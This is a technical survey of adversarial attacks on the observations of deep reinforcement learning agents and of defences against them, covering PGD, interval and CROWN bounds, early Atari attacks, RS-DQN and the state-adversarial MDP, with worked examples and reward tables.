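# Benchmarking robust deep reinforcement learning against attacks on observations: PGD, convex relaxations and the cost in natural reward

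## Observation attacks, the two rewards, and two ways to find the worst perturbation

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make a sequence of decisions. The network acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its weights to earn more. Networks trained this way play video games and control simulated robots well, but in a video game, an image change too faint for a person to notice can make a winning network lose. Robust deep reinforcement learning aims to train networks that still perform well under such tampering.

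Tables comparing the proposed defences usually list the reward an agent earns without interference and the reward it keeps under attack. The tests mostly use four Atari games (Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner) and a few simulated robots. Most of the numbers come from either gradient search, which looks for one harmful perturbation, or certified bounds, which limit the harm that any perturbation could do. Gradient search can underestimate the worst-case harm and certified bounds can overestimate it, so readers need to know which technique produced each number.

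### An agent that plays Pong

In Pong the agent, meaning the program that learns, controls one of two paddles and tries to hit a ball past the other. The state is the situation at one moment, here the positions of the ball and paddles, which the agent receives as an image. An action is a choice such as moving the paddle up, moving it down or leaving it alone. The reward is +1 when the agent wins a point and −1 when it loses one, so a game to 21 ends with a total between −21 and +21. One complete game is an episode. The agent's policy is its rule for turning an observed state into an action, or into a probability for each action.

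Learning algorithms need some way to judge an action whose effect comes later. A Q-value does this: it is the reward the agent can expect in total if it takes a given action in a given state and then carries on with its policy, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1. For the best possible policy, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, set out, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

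Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and E is the average over the possible next states. In Pong, the Q-values of "up" and "down" are close together while the ball is moving away, and far apart just before it reaches the paddle.

DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate these values. The network takes in the image and outputs one value per action, and the agent picks the action with the highest value. During training, the program stores past moves in a buffer, draws random batches from it, and moves each estimate towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation.

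PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy directly. The agent plays for a while, and the algorithm estimates for each step an advantage A, which measures how much better the chosen action turned out than the policy's average in that state. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, write the loss as the average of

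−min( ratio · A, clip(ratio, 1 ± ε_clip) · A )

where the ratio divides the new probability of the action by its old one. The clipping removes any incentive to move the policy far in one update. (The ε_clip in this formula has nothing to do with the size of an attack.) PPO suits robots because its policy can be a bell curve over continuous quantities such as joint torques, and the network then supplies the curve's centre.

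### The attack, the budget and the two rewards

An observation attack changes what the agent sees but not the true state of the environment. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the example of a car that plans its route from a faulty position reading and so can hit a wall. The agent acts on a perturbed state s̃, while the environment computes the reward and the next state from the true state s.

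Without a limit the attacker could replace the image with noise, and the problem would be trivial. The usual limit is the ℓ∞ budget, written ε, which caps the change to each input value separately:

|s̃ᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every input i

Experimenters scale Atari pixels between 0 and 1, so the common budget of 1/255 lets each pixel change by at most one grey level. A pixel with brightness 120 may become 119 or 121. Changes this small are invisible, but they apply to thousands of pixels at once, and a network adds up their effects.

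The same symbol means something different for robots, where the inputs are positions and velocities, and Zhang and colleagues divided each input by its standard deviation before applying the budget. Their budgets for agents trained with DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, ranged from 0.05 for a walking robot to 1.5 for a two-jointed arm. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library of attacks and defences, uses ℓ∞ for agents with a fixed list of actions and ℓ2, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, for agents with continuous actions. Budgets from different environments are therefore not on the same scale.

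Natural reward is the average total reward per episode with no attack, and robust reward is the same average under a named attack at a stated budget. In the 2020 experiments, a plain DQN agent playing Pong had a natural reward of +21, the maximum, and a robust reward of −21, the minimum, under a ten-step gradient attack with ε = 1/255.

The definition has to name the attack because attacks with the same budget can reduce reward by very different amounts. In the same experiments, a plain PPO agent controlling Hopper, a one-legged robot, earned about 3,168 with no attack. With ε = 0.075, it earned 2,915 under random noise and 734 under the strongest of five attacks. Someone who had tried only random noise would have thought the agent fairly robust.

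Much of the method behind these attacks comes from image classification, where an error on one image doesn't affect the next, whereas an agent's mistake changes the situations it faces afterward. If an attack makes the Pong paddle go down instead of up, the agent must choose its next move from a different position, and the attacker can perturb that observation too. A few such moves can bring the agent into positions it rarely met in training. But a wrong move does no harm if the ball is at the far end and the agent has time to correct it.

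So the number of actions an attack changes is a poor predictor of how much reward the agent loses. For this reason, Andam and colleagues distinguish defences that penalise policy changes at each state separately from those that account for the cumulative effect over a whole trajectory.

### Robust training as a minimum over a maximum

Most defences start from a formula that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed for image classifiers:

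minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's weights, x for an input, y for its correct label, L for the loss (a number that is high when the network does badly) and S for the set of perturbations within the budget. The inner maximisation looks for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to make that worst loss small. The inner problem is the attacker's and the outer one the trainer's, and each training step has to deal with both.

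An agent has no correct label, so researchers need a substitute. For DQN, Zhang and colleagues use a₀, the action the agent prefers on the clean input. The margin is the Q-value of a₀ minus the Q-value of some other action. The agent keeps choosing a₀ while every margin is positive and switches once one falls below zero. Finding the highest loss amounts to finding the lowest margin. For PPO, the quantity to maximise is the distance between the policy's action probabilities on the clean and perturbed inputs.

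Solving the inner maximisation exactly is rarely practical, because training would require millions of solutions and each can be slow to compute. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, note that finding the smallest harmful perturbation is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, a common type that outputs max(0, y) for an input y. They cite an exact solver that took several hours on a single input to a network of 300 neurons.

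### Searching by gradient: FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which tells for each pixel whether a brighter or a darker value would raise the loss, and moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L)

If the loss were linear in the input within the budget, this would be the exact worst case. But real networks are nonlinear, so the best direction at the clean input may be wrong slightly further away.

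Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the direction each time:

1. Start at the clean input, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, and move every input value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Clip any value that has left the range from x − ε to x + ε back to the edge of that range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, K. If the search uses several random starts, keep the result with the highest loss.

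Implementations differ in ways that affect the attack's strength. In their Atari tests, Zhang and colleagues started at the clean input and used α = ε/K. With that step size the search cannot leave the budget, so clipping to the budget is unnecessary, but a pixel reaches the edge of the budget only if all K steps push it in the same direction.

Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD finds the worst perturbation, using classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs. For each of five test images per dataset, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points. The searches ended in many different places, but the losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. This led them to conjecture that no method relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist.

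PGD can miss perturbations that change a network's answer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give the example of a handwritten 8 with a budget of 0.1 on pixel values from 0 to 1. PGD with 200 steps and ten random starts found nothing that changed the classifier's answer, but an exhaustive search found a perturbed image within the same budget that the network classified as a 2. One image doesn't show how common the problem is, but it does show that a failed PGD search doesn't prove safety.

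### Bounding from outside: IBP, CROWN and CROWN-IBP

A convex relaxation replaces the set of outputs that the network can produce within the budget with a larger, simpler set, and finds the worst point in that set. Since the larger set contains every real output, no perturbation within the budget can produce an output worse than that point.

The cheapest version is interval bound propagation (IBP). It passes a lower and an upper limit through the network, one layer at a time. Gowal and colleagues describe the procedure with a centre μ and a radius r for every value:

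- At the input, μ is the clean value and r is ε.
- At a linear layer with weights W and offsets b, the new centre is Wμ + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| is the weight matrix with all its minus signs removed.
- At a ReLU, the method applies the function to the lower limit μ − r and to the upper limit μ + r. This is valid because ReLU never decreases.
- At the output, the lowest possible margin is the lower limit for the preferred action minus the upper limit for its rival.

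Removing the minus signs makes the radius safe but large, because every input counts at its most harmful and each unit gets its own worst case, even when no single perturbation could produce all these worst cases at once. Gowal and colleagues recover some precision by merging the last linear layer with the subtraction that gives the margin, so any term shared by both Q-values cancels before the method computes any bounds. The whole method takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

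CROWN, from the 2018 paper by Zhang and colleagues, keeps track of how units depend on the same inputs. It needs a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the value y entering each ReLU. If l is at least 0, the unit is always on and its output is exactly y. If u is at most 0, the unit is always off and its output is exactly 0. Only a unit with l < 0 < u needs an approximation, and CROWN bounds its output between two straight lines. The upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u), with slope u/(u − l). The lower line passes through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1.

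The algorithm then works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with its upper or its lower line according to the sign of the weight attached to it. At the input this leaves one linear function that lies below the margin everywhere within the budget:

margin(x) ≥ c · x + d

The minimum of the right-hand side can be computed without a search, as c · x₀ + d − ε · (sum of the absolute values of c), where x₀ is the clean input. Zhang and colleagues computed a guarantee of this kind for a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

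A minute per input is fast enough for checking a finished network but far too slow for training one. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that linear relaxations can make training hundreds of times slower. It proposes CROWN-IBP, which gets the limits for all the hidden units from a fast IBP pass and runs CROWN's backward pass only once, for the final margins. The backward pass needs more compute as the number of outputs grows, so it suits Atari, where an agent has at most 18 actions.

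The training loss mixes everything:

κ · L(clean) + (1 − κ) · L( −[ (1 − β) · m_IBP + β · m_CROWN-IBP ] )

The two m terms are lower limits on the margins, so any weighted average of them is too. The weight κ sets the balance between ordinary and guaranteed accuracy. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3, the verified error (the share of test images that the bounds fail to prove safe) fell to 7.02%, from 8.55% for the best previous result with IBP alone. On small colour photographs with a budget of 2/255, it fell from 55.88% to 46.03%.

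The tighter method, CROWN, does not always prove more than IBP. Zhang and colleagues checked IBP-trained networks with both methods. On digits at a budget of 0.3, IBP left 10.68% of the images unproved and CROWN left 65.26%. This can happen because CROWN's lower line dips below zero when its slope is positive and y is negative, whereas an interval for a ReLU output never goes below zero. Training with IBP also shapes the weights so that IBP's own bounds are tight.

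Gowal and colleagues concluded from similar results that elaborate relaxations are unnecessary if training raises the budget slowly from zero. Zhang and colleagues replied that IBP's bounds are so loose early on that training often becomes unstable. The 2020 work on agents followed Zhang and colleagues and combined an IBP forward pass with a backward pass, which takes a few times as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network.

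### Two networks small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.5, and the perturbation budget is 0.1. The network has two hidden units, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The margin between the best and second-best actions is the first unit minus the second, minus 0.7. On the clean input, the units are 1.5 and 0.5, so the margin is 0.3.

Within the budget both units stay positive, so the ReLUs change nothing and the margin simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.7. The true worst case is x₂ = 0.4, where the margin is 0.1, so the action is safe. PGD finds this point easily because the gradient is zero for x₁ and 2 for x₂. Steps of 0.05 lower x₂ to 0.45 and then to 0.40, where clipping holds it.

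IBP cannot certify this action, even though it is safe. The first unit has centre 1.5 and radius 0.2, so it lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and the second lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The lowest margin these intervals allow is 1.3 − 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.1. No input produces this margin, because the first unit reaches 1.3 only if x₁ is 0.9, and the second reaches 0.7 only if x₁ is 1.1. CROWN works with the whole expression, so x₁ cancels and the bound is exactly 0.1.

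The other network has a single input, x = 0, again with a budget of 0.1. Its margin is 0.2 − 5 · ReLU(x − 0.05). Up to x = 0.05 the ReLU is off and the margin stays at 0.2. It then falls steeply to −0.05 at x = 0.1, so an attacker can change the action.

PGD started at x = 0 finds a gradient of zero, so it stays there however many steps it takes and returns a margin of 0.2. A random start helps only if it lands above 0.05, which happens one time in four, so with ten random starts the chance that at least one succeeds is about 94%. IBP bounds the ReLU's output between 0 and 0.05 and gets a lower bound of −0.05 on the margin. This bound is exact because with one input and one unit there are no dependencies for IBP to ignore.

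| Method | Lowest margin, two-input network | Lowest margin, one-input network |
|---|---|---|
| True worst case | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| FGSM | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| PGD from the clean input | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| PGD from a random start | 0.1 | −0.05 or 0.2, depending on the start |
| IBP | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| CROWN | 0.1 | −0.05 |

The vanishing gradient is a practical problem for PPO. The penalty that Zhang and colleagues used in 2020 measures how far a perturbation moves the action from the clean one. That distance is at its minimum, zero, at the clean input, so the gradient there is also zero and plain PGD cannot start from that point. They therefore added random noise to each step, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). A small push is enough here because the gradient usually becomes nonzero as soon as the search leaves the clean input, whereas the flat stretch in the one-input network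 is harder to escape.

### Solvers, attacks and certificates

PGD finds a perturbation that an attacker could actually use, so its loss is at most the worst-case loss. A convex relaxation covers every possible perturbation along with some impossible ones, so its loss is at least the worst-case loss. Training to reduce the PGD loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the worst-case loss falls. Training to reduce the relaxation's loss lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the policy may give up ordinary performance to guard against impossible perturbations.

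PGD is used for both training and testing in this literature, and the tables use one name for both. During training, a PGD solver approximates the inner maximisation at each update. At test time, a PGD attack is run against a trained agent with frozen weights to measure its robust reward. In the 2020 Atari table, "SA-DQN (PGD)" refers to the agent trained with the PGD solver, while "PGD attack reward" refers to the test, which was applied to both that agent and the one trained with a convex relaxation.

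Because the PGD attack can miss the worst perturbation, a robust reward measured with it is an optimistic estimate. Running the attack for more steps is a partial check. Zhang and colleagues raised the number of steps from 10 to 50 for their most robust agents and saw no further loss of reward, which suggests that the search had not stopped too early. More steps would not reveal a flat gradient like the one in the one-input network. The loss that the attack maximises also has little to do with the score, because the attack pushes the agent away from its preferred action, and the action the agent switches to may be nearly as good.

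A convex relaxation computes bounds on the network's outputs. It doesn't produce a perturbed image to show the agent, so a robust reward can't be measured "under IBP". Relaxations are used in training, in place of the PGD solver, and in certification, which means proving that no perturbation within the budget changes the agent's action at a given step. The action certification rate is the share of steps with such a proof. A missing proof is weak evidence that the agent is vulnerable at that step, because the bound may be loose, as it was for the two-input network.

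Certifying a whole game is much harder than certifying a step. If every step of an episode is certified, the attacked episode runs exactly like the clean one, and the total reward is certain for that starting position. Each uncertified step opens a branch, because the agent might take different actions and the game continues differently after each. With two possible actions at each of 30 uncertified steps, there are more than a billion episodes to play out. Later work therefore reports a figure that takes less computation, the greedy worst-case reward, which at each step follows only the worst action that the bounds cannot rule out.

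## 2017 to 2019: the first attacks on game-playing agents and the first defences

Researchers had known for several years that tiny perturbations could fool image classifiers, and in early 2017 several groups tried the same on agents. In January, *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) showed that perturbed inputs mislead DQN agents and that a perturbation computed for one DQN can also mislead another. Behzadan and Munir used such perturbations to steer an agent while it was still learning. Most later work attacked agents that had finished training, which is also how later benchmarks measure robust reward.

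### Making the preferred action less likely

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked agents playing the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained some agents with DQN and others with TRPO (trust region policy optimisation, a forerunner of PPO) or A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), two algorithms that adjust a policy directly. A3C also learns to estimate the value of each state. For each game and algorithm, they trained five agents, kept at most three of the best, and averaged the reward over ten episodes.

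Their attack applied one FGSM step to every observation. In place of a correct label, Huang and colleagues used the action that the agent prefers, a*, on the assumption that a well-trained agent usually prefers the right one. The loss is then −log π(a* | s), where π(a* | s) is the probability that the policy gives to a* in state s. Raising this loss lowers the probability of a*. Later tables call the attack MinBest and credit it to this paper. Its objective is:

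minimise π(a* | s̃) over all s̃ within the budget, where a* is the most probable action in the true state s

Gradient-based attacks need an adjustment to work on DQN agents. These agents always take the action with the highest Q-value, so the probability of the preferred action is 1 and stays at 1 when a pixel changes slightly. The gradient is therefore zero for almost every input. To get a usable gradient, Huang and colleagues converted the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, which gives each action a share proportional to e^Q. They used these probabilities only to compute the attack, and the agent still chose the action with the highest Q-value.

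With a budget of ε = 0.001, the attack often cut the reward by half or more. This budget is about a quarter of one grey level, so rounding the image to ordinary 8-bit pixels removes the perturbation. An attacker would therefore have to change the network's input directly rather than the stored image. DQN agents were more vulnerable than the others, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

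Huang and colleagues also tried an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of all the changes and so lets the attacker concentrate them in a few pixels. Of the budgets they tried, this one reduced reward the most for the same ε. In one Pong frame, the best ℓ1 perturbation added a fake ball below the real one. A person could see that change, so the result is weak evidence about invisible attacks.

The attacker didn't always need access to the agent's own network. Perturbations computed on another agent trained with the same algorithm did less damage than those computed on the agent itself, and perturbations computed on an agent trained with a different algorithm did even less, but in most games even these reduced the reward significantly.

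### Choosing when to attack

An agent's mistakes matter more at some moments than at others, and two groups used this to attack fewer steps. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) attacked an A3C agent playing Pong. A3C's value estimate rises when the agent is close to scoring, so they applied an FGSM perturbation only when the estimate for the clean frame was above 1.4, which happened on about 120 frames per episode. Attacking every tenth frame with the same budget of 0.001 perturbed about 125 frames but did much less harm.

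They also found that an attacker can save computation without choosing when to attack. Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the next nine worked as well as computing one for every frame, presumably because consecutive Pong frames look much alike.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, based the choice on how strongly the agent prefers one action over another:

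c(s) = (highest action probability in s) − (lowest action probability in s)

The attacker perturbs the observation only when c(s) reaches a threshold. In Pong, c(s) is largest when the paddle must move immediately. For DQN agents, the attack uses a softmax to turn the Q-values into probabilities.

At each step they chose to attack, Lin and colleagues searched for a perturbation that would make the agent take its least preferred action. They used an optimisation method by Carlini and Wagner, which is slower than FGSM, and stopped it when the largest pixel change fell below 0.007, a little under two grey levels. Across five Atari games, attacking about 25% of the steps reduced the reward as much as attacking all of them.

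They also proposed an "enchanting" attack, which tries to lead the agent to a state the attacker has chosen. A planner samples 2,000 action sequences and uses a video model's predictions of the resulting frames to find one that should end near the target. The attacker perturbs the observation so that the agent takes the first planned action, then plans again from the new state. For targets fewer than 40 steps away, this succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the video model predicted less accurately.

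Limiting the number of attacked steps helps an attacker avoid detection. It matters less for measuring a defence, and most later tables report rewards under attacks on every step.

### Aiming at the worst action

Suppose an agent's Q-values are 2.0 for "up", 1.9 for "stay" and −1.0 for "down". An attack that only makes "up" less likely may switch the agent to "stay", which lowers expected reward by 0.1. Switching the agent to "down" would lower expected reward by 3.0.

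*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017; published at a conference in 2018) describes an attack that raises the probability of the worst action, whereas MinBest lowers the probability of the best one. The attacker minimises −log π(a_w | s), where a_w is the action with the lowest Q-value. The attack relies on accurate Q-values, because otherwise the action with the lowest estimate may not be the worst.

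The worst action may also be out of reach within the budget. Their main attack handles this by checking several candidates:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the true state and scale it to length one.
2. Move from the true state by several random distances in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Record which action the agent would take at each of these points.
4. Show the agent the point whose action has the lowest Q-value in the true state.

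They compared this with random noise checked in the same way, with a version that takes many successive gradient steps, and with the attack by Huang and colleagues. The tests used two small control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. The attack with candidates along one gradient direction did the most damage, followed by random noise and then the multi-step version. The multi-step version probably did worse because it used its final point without comparing the resulting actions. Random search is also easier here than in Atari games because the observations contain only a few numbers.

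Robots have continuous actions, so an attacker cannot pick the worst one from a list. Pattanaik and colleagues used DDPG, which trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the Q-value of any action, and they followed the critic's gradient to lower that value. Zhang and colleagues later found a mistake in this method. The attack should measure how bad the agent's new action is in the true state, but the formula also changed the state in which the critic evaluated the action. An observation could then get a low score because it looked like a bad situation, even if the action it triggered was harmless. The corrected version, applied over several steps, was more successful.

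In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) called attacks that perturb each observation separately "myopic", because the worst action now need not lead to the worst outcome later. A robust reward measured with these attacks can therefore be too high even when the search at each step works perfectly.

### Training on attacked frames

The first defences copied adversarial training from image classification, which attacks the network during training so that it learns from the attacked inputs. Kos and Song retrained their Pong agent with random noise or FGSM perturbations on every frame. The retrained agent withstood FGSM attacks, including some much larger than those it had trained on. But when they mapped which action the network chose for images around a given frame, the map was at least as fragmented as before. They warned that slower, optimisation-based attacks might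 still work.

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, tested a similar idea on DQN agents in Breakout and Pong. Once an agent had nearly finished learning, they perturbed each new frame with a fixed probability, using FGSM with a budget of 0.004, or about one grey level. The attacked frames went into the memory from which DQN draws its training batches. The reward fell and then recovered when they attacked 20% or 40% of the frames, but it didn't recover within the experiment when they attacked 80% or 100%. They attributed this to the memory needing enough attacked frames before random batches represent them properly.

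The recovered agents played almost as well as ordinary agents when there was no attack, and better than them under an FGSM attack on every frame. According to Zhang and colleagues, the defence raised the reward under attack in Pong from −21 to −5, so the agent still lost more points than it won.

Zhang and colleagues then trained their own agents by this method, attacking half of the frames, and tested them with ten-step PGD at 1/255. The average rewards were:

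| Game | Natural reward | Reward under ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10.1 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | 25.4 | 0.0 |
| BankHeist | 1,126 | 9.4 |
| RoadRunner | 22,944 | 14.0 |

The defence had almost no effect against the stronger attack, and in BankHeist the agent did worse than an undefended DQN, which kept a reward of 56.4. The defence also lowered natural reward, which was 21.0 for an undefended agent in Pong. The comparison is imperfect because Behzadan and Munir had reported results for 40% and 80% of frames but not for 50%. However, a slightly smaller share of frames seems unlikely to have closed a gap this large.

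There are two plausible causes. The training attack was a single gradient step, so the agent never trained on the perturbations that a longer search finds. The training loss was also the ordinary DQN loss, which rewards accurate Q-values but has no term that keeps the action the same on the clean and the attacked frame. Natural reward dropped for a different reason. A DQN's outputs determine both its moves and the targets it learns from, so disturbing those outputs during training corrupts both. In *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) studied another drawback, the large amount of play that such training needs, and proposed a way of exploring that uses it more efficiently.

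Pattanaik and colleagues also retrained their agents under attack, but they tested them on changed physics, such as a heavier cart or a longer pole. The agents improved on these tests, which doesn't show that they could resist attacks on their observations. When Zhang and colleagues trained DDPG agents this way on the Hopper robot, with attacks at every step, natural reward fell from 3,302 to 973 and reward under the strongest of five attacks fell from 606 to 24. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) points out that these early defences don't guarantee higher reward under attack.

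### RS-DQN: a separate network for acting

*Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Stalder and colleagues, 2019) introduced RS-DQN (Robust Student-DQN), which trains two networks at once. The Q-network learns with the usual DQN loss, while a student network plays the game and learns to imitate the Q-network's preferred action. The robust training applies only to the student, so it doesn't distort the Q-values.

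Imitation also provides the missing label. The student's task is now ordinary classification, with the Q-network's preferred action as the correct answer, and defences for classifiers apply directly. Fischer and colleagues tried two. The first uses a one-step PGD solver to find a frame s̃ on which the student is less likely to repeat its own preferred action, and then minimises

−log S(a_Q | s̃)

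where a_Q is the Q-network's preferred action on the clean frame and S is the student's probability for it. The second passes intervals through the student's layers, as in IBP, and trains the student to choose a_Q for every image in the budget. Training begins with the ordinary imitation loss and gradually shifts weight to the interval loss, while the budget grows from 0 to 1/255.

Fischer and colleagues trained each agent for 4 million frames and tested it over 15 games, with a four-step PGD attack at ε = 0.004. They also ran a version in which an attacker perturbed frames during training to reinforce the agent's current choice. This makes training look successful, although the agent may play badly once the perturbations stop. Each pair in the table gives the natural reward and then the reward under the four-step attack. Fischer and colleagues reported no PGD rewards for the certified student.

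| Game | Plain DQN | PGD-trained student | PGD-trained student, attacked during training | Certified student, natural only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.2 / −20.7 | 16.7 / 15.9 | 19.7 / 18.1 | 5.1 |
| Freeway | 33.0 / 0.0 | 29.3 / 27.9 | 32.9 / 32.5 | 32.5 |
| BankHeist | 222 / 3 | 113 / 121 | 239 / 191 | 154 |
| RoadRunner | 9,407 / 0 | 11,920 / 9,293 | 12,107 / 5,753 | 5,167 |

The PGD-trained student kept most of its reward in Pong and Freeway, where plain DQN lost all of its reward. The averages for BankHeist and RoadRunner are very uncertain. In RoadRunner, the average natural reward of 12,107 has a standard deviation of 15,817 over 15 games, so its standard error is about 4,100. The agents usually learned only the first level, so they scored well in some episodes and close to zero in others.

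The certified student was the first agent with a proven margin around its actions. Fischer and colleagues measured this margin by searching for the largest budget at which the bounds still proved that the action would stay the same. Averaged over the games they played, that budget ranged from 1.1 grey levels in Pong to 2.0 in Freeway. For plain DQN it was practically zero. The certified student appears to have lost much of its natural reward in Pong, where it scored 5.1 and plain DQN scored 20.2. Part of that gap may come from how they chose the networks, since they took plain DQN's weights from its best point in training and the certified student's from the end.

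All the natural rewards in BankHeist and RoadRunner are low, more because of the short training and other details of the set-up than because of robustness. These held back the defended and undefended agents alike. The plain DQN in these experiments earned only 222 in BankHeist, while the plain DQN that Zhang and colleagues trained for 6 million frames earned 1,308.

### Different games, budgets and step counts

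Huang et al., Kos and Song, Lin et al., Behzadan and Munir, and Fischer et al. have only Pong in common among the games they tested, and even their Pong results don't measure the same thing. Kos and Song attacked an A3C agent that saw 42 by 42 pixel images, using one gradient step and a budget of 0.001. Fischer et al. attacked agents that saw four 84 by 84 pixel frames at a time, using four gradient steps and a budget of 0.004. Lin et al. allowed changes of up to 0.007 and counted how few time steps they needed to attack. Pattanaik et al. used no Atari games and limited the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation. Most of the early papers also published their results as curves, from which exact rewards are hard to read.

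*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Peng, Sun et al., 2019) compared many attacks in games, robot control and driving. It also included attacks on the agent's actions and on the environment itself, which are separate problems from observation attacks.

These differences carried over when one paper reprinted another's results. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues compared their SA-DQN agents with earlier defences, reprinting the RS-DQN figures for the student attacked during training. Its rewards without and with an attack were 239 and 191 on BankHeist, and 12,107 and 5,753 on RoadRunner. They noted that the RS-DQN figures came from a four-step attack, which is weaker than the ten-step attack used on the other agents in the table. Fischer and colleagues had also run a 50-step attack on the same student, which lowered its reward to 132 on BankHeist and 5,147 on RoadRunner,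 though both drops from the four-step results are well within the noise of 15 games.

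## 2020: a formal model in which robustness and reward can conflict

The early defences had no theory connecting a change in one action to the loss of reward over a whole episode. Zhang and colleagues introduced one in 2020, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). They used it to prove that some environments have no policy that is best in every state once an attacker is present, and to derive the training penalty used in their defence.

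### The SA-MDP

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of an agent in an environment. It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), rewards R(s, a, s′) and the discount factor γ. The next state depends only on the current state and action. The state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) adds a set B(s) for each state s, containing the observations that an attacker may show the agent when the true state is s. In the Atari experiments, B(s) contains every image whose pixels each differ from the true image by at most one grey level.

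At each step the adversary, a function ν, picks an observation ν(s) from B(s), and the agent draws an action from π(a | ν(s)). The next state and reward still depend on the true state s.

The SA-MDP differs from two similar older models. In a robust MDP, the adversary changes the transition probabilities, for instance by making a robot heavier, and the agent sees the true state. In a partially observable MDP, the agent sees an unreliable observation, but the probability of each observation in each state is fixed in advance. In an SA-MDP, the adversary chooses the observations that most harm the agent's policy, so changing the policy also changes what the agent sees.

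### Computing the strongest adversary

Suppose that the policy π is fixed, as it is when researchers test a trained agent. Let Ṽ(s) be the expected discounted reward from state s when the agent faces its strongest adversary. Zhang and colleagues proved that it satisfies a Bellman equation:

Ṽ(s) = min over s̃ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | s̃) · Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γ · Ṽ(s′) ]

The action probabilities depend on the false observation s̃, while the transitions and rewards depend on the true state s. The equation resembles the one for Q-values, except that it takes a minimum over the adversary's choice of observation instead of a maximum over the agent's actions.

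An algorithm can solve it by starting with Ṽ = 0 everywhere and sweeping through the states until the values stop changing. In each state, it tries every allowed observation and keeps the lowest result as the new value. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99, about 460 sweeps are enough to reduce the error a hundredfold.

If the agent's policy is fixed and depends only on the current observation, the adversary's problem is an ordinary MDP. The adversary's actions are the observations it can show, its reward is the negative of the agent's, and a large penalty rules out observations outside B(s). Every finite MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and needs no memory, so a strongest adversary always exists, and an attacker gains nothing by remembering earlier steps or randomising.

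The sweeps are practical only for small problems. An Atari agent that sees four frames of 84 by 84 pixels has 28,224 inputs. If each input can rise or fall by one grey level or stay the same, the attacker has about 10^13,466 observations to choose from in a single state. Researchers can therefore only approximate the strongest adversary for such agents.

### Three states and two actions

Zhang and colleagues illustrated the model with an environment that has three states (1, 2 and 3) and two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving takes the agent from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. The agent earns 1 for leaving state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so earning 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, the highest possible value. The adversary may show any state as any other.

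Without an attack, the best policy moves in state 1 and stays in states 2 and 3. Its value is 100 from every starting state. The adversary can make the agent earn 0 at every step by showing state 1 as state 2, so that the agent stays where it should move, and showing states 2 and 3 as state 1, so that the agent moves where it should stay.

The same attack works against any deterministic policy that stays after one observation and moves after another. Only two of the eight deterministic policies, "always stay" and "always move", are immune, because they ignore the observation. A policy that picks each action with probability one half also ignores the observation, and it earns a reward of 1 on half of its steps on average, with or without an attack.

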